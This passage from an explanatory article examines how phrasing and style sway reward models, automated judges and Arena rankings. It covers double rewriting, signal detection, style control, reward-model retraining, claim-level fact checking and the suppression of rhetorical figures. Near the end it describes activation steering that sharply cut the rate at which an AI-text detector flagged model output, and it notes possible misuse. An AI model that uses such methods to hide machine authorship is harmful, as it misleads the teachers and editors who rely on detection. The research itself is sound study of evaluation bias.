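Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos. Across the whole set of reviews, as the researchers added more typos, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing the average scores of the two kinds of review became increasingly wrong.

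The difference matters for real reward models too. Reber and colleagues tested several leading models and found a much smaller apparent effect of length with double rewriting than with a simple comparison of long and short responses. Some of the higher reward for long answers may therefore come from other things those answers contain. The method is also cheap, at about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

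For phrasing, the researcher would have a model make a plain answer memorable and then make the result plain again, or do the reverse with an answer that was memorable to begin with. The estimate is:

effect on score = average of (score of memorable rewrite − score of plain rewrite)

Reber and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is right on average under two assumptions, one of which is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a model turns "Writing down your worries before bed may help some people fall asleep sooner" into "A worry written down is a worry put to bed", and then turns that into "Writing down a worry settles it". Both rewrites have lost the original's caution, so the loss cancels out when they are compared. But if the model tends to add "may" when it writes plainly, the plain rewrite will make a weaker claim than the memorable one.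 Rewriting twice won't fix this, so people would still have to compare the strength of the two claims.

The other assumption is that unwanted changes affect the score equally in both versions. This could also fail, since a misplaced comma might spoil an aphorism but go unnoticed in a long explanation.

Zamaraeva and colleagues gave reward models minimal pairs, each made up of an author's original and a single rewrite. A second rewrite could have made that comparison fairer, and could do the same in experiments with people. If a person wrote one version and a model wrote the other, readers may be reacting to any of the model's habits. With double rewriting, both versions come from the model.

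In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the method to compare automated preferences with human ones. They built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer was better.

The researchers calculated how often a model preferred the answer with more of the feature, and how often it disagreed with the human majority. They needed the second figure because a model and the human raters could each choose the answer with more jargon in half of the pairs and still disagree about every pair. On average, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Memorable phrasing could be added as a sixth feature, but the raters would then have to say how likely each answer was to be true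 instead of choosing the better one.

### More credulous or less discerning?

If people in the experiment accept more claims in the memorable wording, they may have become readier to believe claims in general, or worse at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory can separate these two effects, which average ratings can't. Psychologists use it to study decisions such as whether a faint sound was there.

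Signal detection theory assumes that every claim gives the reader some feeling of truth, which is stronger on average for true claims but varies from claim to claim. The reader accepts a claim when the feeling is above a cutoff. Two numbers describe her judgements. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average feelings for true and false claims, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means she leans towards accepting claims.

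d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The results below are invented.

| Illustrative result | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
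| Plain wording | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Memorable wording, readers more credulous | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| Memorable wording, readers also less discerning | 70% | 52% | 0.47 | −0.29 |

In the second row, memorable wording leads people to accept more claims of both kinds, but they are no worse at telling them apart. Acceptance rises from 70 to 80 percent for true claims and from 40 to 52 percent for false ones. The gap shrinks from 30 to 28 points, but the rise for true claims is slightly larger on the bell curve, so sensitivity hardly changes. In the third row, the wording increases acceptance of only the false claims, and sensitivity falls by about 40 percent.

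The harm from credulity depends on how many of the claims are true. If half are true, readers in the first row judge 65 percent of claims correctly and those in the second row 64 percent. If 90 percent are true, the more credulous readers in the second row do better, judging 77 percent correctly compared with 69 percent. But they also accept 52 percent of the false claims instead of 40 percent, and believing one false claim about a drug could matter more than believing a dozen true ones about planets.

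The memorable claims in this experiment are true exactly as often as the plain ones, so any belief the wording adds is unjustified. This holds even in the second row, where readers tell true claims from false ones as well as before. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect for long explanations.

A change in the criterion doesn't show whether the reader lowered her standards for memorable sentences or whether those sentences felt truer to her, because both would produce the same numbers. The calculation also assumes that feelings about true and false claims vary equally. Researchers who collect ratings from 0 to 100 can avoid that assumption by using AUC, which Steyvers and colleagues used. A d′ of 0.78 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71.

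### Taking style out of a ranking

Far more people vote on AI answers than take part in psychology experiments. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, using a strength β for each model instead of a reward model's score for each answer.

Long, neatly formatted answers might win votes whatever their content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group then running the site, therefore added measures of style to the formula:

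P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The four z values measure how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Each is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, then put on a common scale. Before scaling, the length difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The γ values, estimated from the votes, measure how much each feature helps an answer win. Because they account for these effects separately, β should be closer to the strength of the model's content.

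Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, while the three formatting features had effects between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, an answer that much longer than its rival would win about 56 percent of the time instead of 50. The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank before style control | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
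| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and tone as factors. They used a Gemini model to label the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. A very positive tone helped a little (0.029) and a neutral one hurt a little (−0.026), but length still mattered far more (0.238). Emojis made almost no difference.

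Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking with different users. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have associated the wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that something else about the slower answers could explain the preference.

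These adjustments are not experiments. LMSYS points out that working through a problem step by step can make an answer longer and better, so controlling for length may remove some real quality as well as padding. The effects of style also depend on the task. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the ranking of models with web search would no longer use style control by default, because style affected votes differently there.

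Arena has continued to add corrections as it notices new biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added one in May 2026 for votes that favoured the answer on the left. Another corrected for an advantage that models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

### Figures that nobody counted

The formula can correct only for features that someone has measured. If voters favor answers that end with an aphorism and no z value records those endings, a model that uses them more often will have a higher β as a result.

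Suppose two models are equally good, but one ends 60 percent of its answers with an aphorism and the other 10 percent. Suppose also that an aphorism adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into one it wins 55 percent of the time. The first model will then seem stronger by about:

(0.60 − 0.10) × 0.2 = 0.10

This is about 17 points on the Elo scale that such rankings normally use. The top two models in Scale AI's September 2025 ranking were 19 points apart.

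Arena could have a model count closing aphorisms, much as Chen and colleagues had a model label tone, and add the count to the formula. But the resulting γ would show only that answers with aphorisms win more often, which might be because better answers have more to sum up. It would also measure what users like, not necessarily what they believe.

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that checks facts directly. It extracts claims from the two answers being compared, uses search agents to estimate the probability that each claim is true, and averages the results for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. This comparison counts for 25 percent of the ranking, and users' votes make up the rest. Users have to switch this ranking on. After labelling more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people like a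 model and how factual it is.

This ranking can penalise a model for a false statement however well it is phrased, and nobody has to list the figures of speech in advance. But it covers only claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. The line about Mercury completing its year before it completes a turn would probably qualify. "A worry written down is a worry put to bed" is too vague to check, so the system would skip it. An answer with nothing else to check can do no worse than tie in the factual comparison.

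## What can evaluators and developers do about it?

A fact-checker that skips vague lines does not discourage a model from writing them, so developers and evaluators also need to address phrasing directly. Developers can adjust the reward model or edit the finished answers, and evaluators can account for phrasing when they compare models. Relying on readers to discount memorable phrasing is less promising, because a caution about poetic wording did not reliably weaken the effect of rhyme, and chatbot users rarely get the accuracy feedback that taught students to distrust a bad adviser.

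### Retraining the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare automated preferences with human ones, and they also tried to repair the reward models they tested. They first measured how well five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) predicted which of two answers would win. The average correlation was −0.12 when people chose, meaning that an answer with more of a feature was slightly less likely to win, and +0.36 when a reward model chose. For example, people preferred the longer answer in 33.7 percent of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1 percent.

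The training data may explain part of this. All four reward models were trained on the same preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, answers with a list won 65.5 percent of the time against answers without one, and answers with jargon won 54.4 percent of the time against answers without it. A reward model can turn a weak preference, like the one for jargon, into a strong one.

The repair adds new training pairs in which the feature always loses:

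1. Find pairs of answers in which neither has the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it.
3. Keep the original winner as the winner.
4. Train the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, mixed for some features with ordinary examples.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Results differed widely between the features, as shown here in percentage points.

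| Feature | Change in how often the model prefers it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for the whole improvement, and they are the only features whose intervals exclude zero. The result for vagueness needs some caution. Its test questions required expert knowledge, so the three judges were authors of the paper, who had already classed vagueness as a fault. For lists, the reward models agreed with people fairly well before the training, which overcorrected them.

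None of the five features is a figure of speech. A developer could add closing aphorisms by the same steps, but always putting them in the losing answer would teach the reward model to punish them. Let ℓ be the better answer's lead without the aphorism, and d the score that an aphorism adds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

loss = log(1 + e^−(ℓ − d))

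This keeps falling as d becomes more negative, so these pairs set no limit on the penalty. If a model's aphorisms are true as often as its plain sentences, the reward model should ignore them. The developer could therefore add the aphorism to the losing answer in a random half of the pairs and to the winning answer in the other half:

average loss = ½ log(1 + e^−(ℓ − d)) + ½ log(1 + e^−(ℓ + d))

For any given lead, this is lowest when d is zero. Each added aphorism would have to restate something already in the answer. Otherwise, the reward model would also be learning about content.

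Developers would also have to measure success differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a reward model as improved when it agrees with people more often, which makes sense for jargon that people dislike. But if people favour a claim because of its phrasing, a reward model that matches them perfectly will make the same mistake. A better test would check whether the model scores a plain true claim above a matched false one that is more memorable, using pairs like the claims about Venus and Mercury.

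### Rewriting answers before judging them

Evaluators can change what the judge reads instead of changing the judge. Formatting is the easiest thing to remove, because a short program can strip out markdown, the code that produces headings and bold type, without changing any words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five automated judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown. Four of the five strongly preferred the markdown version. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human raters chose it 57 percent of the time on average.

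Evaluators can use a language model to rewrite answers in the same style before judging them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied judges that favour their own answers, and used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the answers of two competing models in a shared style. With an "attractive" style, self-preference scores fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 percent for the 70B version. With a "humorous" style, the score fell from 8.4 to 5.9 percent for a small Qwen model. Using the same style for all the answers seems to reduce a judge's bias. But neither style was plain, and a judge with less self-preference isn't necessarily better at recognising the truth.

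The instructions to the rewriter matter a great deal. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to put consumer complaints into a standard style for a study of fairness. Its instructions were to keep every claim, "including its strength and certainty", and to add no evidence. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) instead rewrote sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI had written them. Its instructions ban "modal hedges", words such as "may" and "might". They also turn recommendations into statements of fact, so that advice to add an experiment becomes a report that the experiment is missing.

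Using the second set of instructions would defeat the purpose of the comparison, because an evaluator would have to remove the "may" from the plain advice about writing down worries. That would bring the advice closer to the sweeping aphorism, which has no hedge, and the judge could no longer reward the advice for its caution.

Rewriting takes at least one extra model call per answer, and it can hide an answer's faults as well as its style. For example, GPT-4o corrected typos it should have left alone. Evaluators could have people compare a sample of rewrites with the originals to check whether the facts or the degree of certainty changed.

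They can also do the reverse and add a figure of speech to see whether it sways a judge. *BiasScope* (2026) has a prompt that could be adapted for this. A model given the prompt must work a chosen bias into an answer while keeping the final conclusion word for word. That would suit adding an antithesis in the middle of an explanation but not a closing aphorism, which would change the ending. The prompt also lets the model edit the reasoning freely, so a tester would need to forbid new arguments.

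### Checking one claim at a time

An evaluator can also take the answer apart. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a text into short factual claims and checks each against a reference source. Its first test was on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The score is a simple share:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims extracted

Later systems, including Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) and Arena's factual ranking, replaced the fixed source with web searches. Splitting the text into a list of bare statements removes most of the phrasing before the checker sees it.

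Splitting a quotable sentence takes some interpretation, though. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Coffee doesn't give you energy; it borrows it from tomorrow."

| Claim in the sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Black coffee supplies almost no energy | True, since a cup has about two calories |
| Coffee makes people feel more alert for a while | True for most people |
| People who drink coffee are more tired the next day | Too broad: a large dose late in the day can shorten sleep, but one morning cup is unlikely to |
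| Tomorrow's extra tiredness matches today's extra alertness | Impossible to check as it stands |

Two of the four claims are true, so the sentence scores 50 percent. A system that extracted only the first two would score it at 100 percent, even though the other two make it sound wise. A plain answer might make two claims, both true: "Coffee can make you feel more alert, but a lot of it late in the day may shorten your sleep."

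Evaluators should therefore report how many claims were too vague to check, as well as how many were true and false. A single percentage is easy to inflate. If the chatbot added 16 trivial truths about coffee beans to its saying, 18 of 20 claims would pass and the score would rise to 90 percent, even though the answer still contained the same bad advice. Counting the unsupported claims, or giving more weight to claims a reader might act on, would guard against this. The method is also expensive, since one long answer can require dozens of searches.

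Ease of reading still matters to users, so it deserves its own score. One judge can rate accuracy from the list of claims alone, while another rates how clear and usable the original answer is. Wu and Aji, who found that raters were more lenient towards false answers than towards short ones, proposed separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved automated judgements of accuracy but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers. The scores for accuracy and ease of reading also have to stay separate afterwards, because a lively style can make up for an error when the points are added together, as in a rubric like the museum curator's, which rewards both accurate information and engaging language.

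### Turning down one figure

Developers can also try to make the model write differently. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tested several ways of reducing epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a speaker corrects a statement, often to make it grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In English speeches, Claude models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human orators. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. Boggia made seven such comparisons, and neither of these differences would be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Still, they suggest that developers should look at each kind of writing separately before suppressing the figure.

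Boggia tested the remedies in Italian, counting the figure with an automatic detector.

| Remedy | Uses per 10,000 words, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Writing six versions and keeping the one with the fewest | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished text | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Training on plain example answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |
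| Preference training on plain and emphatic pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |

The instruction takes almost no extra computation, but it made no significant difference to promotional writing. Keeping the best of six versions means generating all six, and rewriting takes a second pass. Training the open model Qwen2.5-7B on example answers took 797 pairs and a single graphics processor.

In a small trial with 570 training pairs, preference training made the figure of speech more common, even though the model had learned to tell which answer in each pair was the plain one. This shows that a model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to write the better kind. A developer who repairs only the reward model should still check the finished answers.

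The training on examples produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can apply at partial strength. In argumentative essays, the figure appeared 51.3 times per 10,000 words with the adapter off, 12.3 times at three-quarters strength and not at all at full strength. In promotional writing, it first rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength, so developers need to test the setting for each genre. Boggia aims for the human rate, about 12 for Italian essays, rather than zero, because a correction can be a useful part of an argument.

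That target is unreliable. When Boggia checked an early version of the detector by hand, 82 percent of its matches in model text were real examples, but only 17 percent of those in human text were, so the true human rate may be well below 12. Boggia also didn't measure whether the plainer texts kept their meaning, and nobody asked readers whether they found those texts less believable. The paper's other remedies are only proposals. They include cleaning the training data, making the model less likely to begin such a phrase, and altering its internal activity.

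### Subtracting a style from the model

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, did alter models' internal activity, though they targeted AI style as a whole. They had a base model and its fully trained version continue the same human texts. As each model wrote, they recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, that roughly represents what the later training added. They then removed that direction while the trained model was writing:

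x′ = x − α(v · x)v

Here x is the list of activations at one point, v · x is how far x extends along v, and α sets how much to remove. Finding the direction took only 25 example texts for each model.

The researchers used Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, to test texts from 11 open models. Before they removed the direction, Pangram flagged at least 95 percent of each model's texts. Removing it lowered that figure by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven models, by 36 for another and by less than 10 for the remaining three. Removing random directions, which they also tried in four models, lowered the figure by at most 1.6 points, so the effect came from this direction in particular.

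The answers got worse in other ways. An automated judge scored them 0.76 points lower for fluency and 0.74 points lower for relevance after the change. That erased about 45 percent of the trained models' 1.69-point lead over the base models in fluency, and about 26 percent of their 2.82-point lead in relevance. People who compared 60 pairs noticed a loss of fluency but no loss of relevance. Removing more of the direction damaged the answers more.

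In the examples that Anand and colleagues inspected, the altered texts were often more direct and had less rhetorical structure. However, they measured what a detector could recognise, and did not count figures of speech or ask anyone whether a claim was true. Their method also needs the model's weights and its base version, so only the developer could use it on a closed model. One of the three models that barely changed was a version of Tülu 3, in which "rather than" had not become more common during preference training.

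### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* explains that an earlier version had a section called "Use appropriate style", with default guidance on formatting and delivery. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values. The new version "retires most detailed style guidance", according to the release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

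Two of the five values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec still apply to phrasing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An aphorism that omits a needed "may" fails the first value. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That promise concerns deliberate campaigns more than a memorable closing line in an answer to an everyday question.

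In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, writes that these include being "calibrated" and "non-manipulative". Calibration means that the confidence a model expresses should match its evidence, which would rule out most sayings about uncertain findings but not well-phrased statements of established ones. It is harder to say whether good phrasing could ever count as manipulation, because rhyme can influence people without their noticing, even though a true claim in a pleasing sentence doesn't deceive them.

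Rules like these matter only if models follow them. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which still included style at the time, but the tests predate the October revision by seven months.

OpenAI also changes its models' style through ordinary updates. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing". These changes could have opposite effects on belief, since removing caveats makes an answer sound surer, while removing flat declarations makes it sound less sure. Another update that month cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and one in October reduced flattery in the version of GPT-6 for free users. The notes give no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the phrasing changed or whether readers' trust changed with it.

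### What plainer answers could cost

Plain text can be harder to use. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did, and the models that Anand and colleagues altered wrote less fluently. Some rhetorical figures also help people remember advice they will need in a hurry. For example, "Stop, drop and roll" is more useful to someone whose clothes are on fire than a paragraph on how to smother flames.

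This is a good reason to keep some figures of speech, but it only weakly supports keeping them in uncertain claims. Plain wording doesn't have to be clumsy, and German readers found plain versions of proverbs easier to understand than the originals. A developer could let a model use a memorable line when the claim is well supported and the answer has already stated the claim and its limits plainly. The model would have to distinguish fairly reliably between its well-supported claims and the rest.

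A suppressed figure of speech may also come back in another form. Boggia's Italian detector looked for a few patterns, such as "not X but Y" and "Not X. Y". A model that switched to the Italian for "rather than", or ended its paragraphs with aphorisms, would get a perfect score. Keeping the version with the fewest matches makes this more likely, because it favours figures the detector misses. To check for this, researchers could count a wide range of figures before and after the change, including some the developer didn't target, and have readers judge the claims in both sets of answers.

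Removing the signs of AI style may take away a useful warning. The detector Pangram flagged 99.8 percent of one Llama model's texts before Anand and colleagues altered the model, and about 27 percent afterwards. They acknowledge that people could misuse the method to make machine text harder to detect. Teachers and editors who rely on such a detector would then miss much of that text.

Chatbot users would lose much less, because they already know that an AI wrote the answer. Ordinary readers also often miss the warning, and recognised fewer than half of the AI-rewritten LinkedIn posts. Even a reader who recognises the style learns only that an AI probably wrote the text, which does little to help her tell a model's true claims from its false ones. A label naming the model would give her the same information more reliably, as long as it stayed attached when somebody copied the text.
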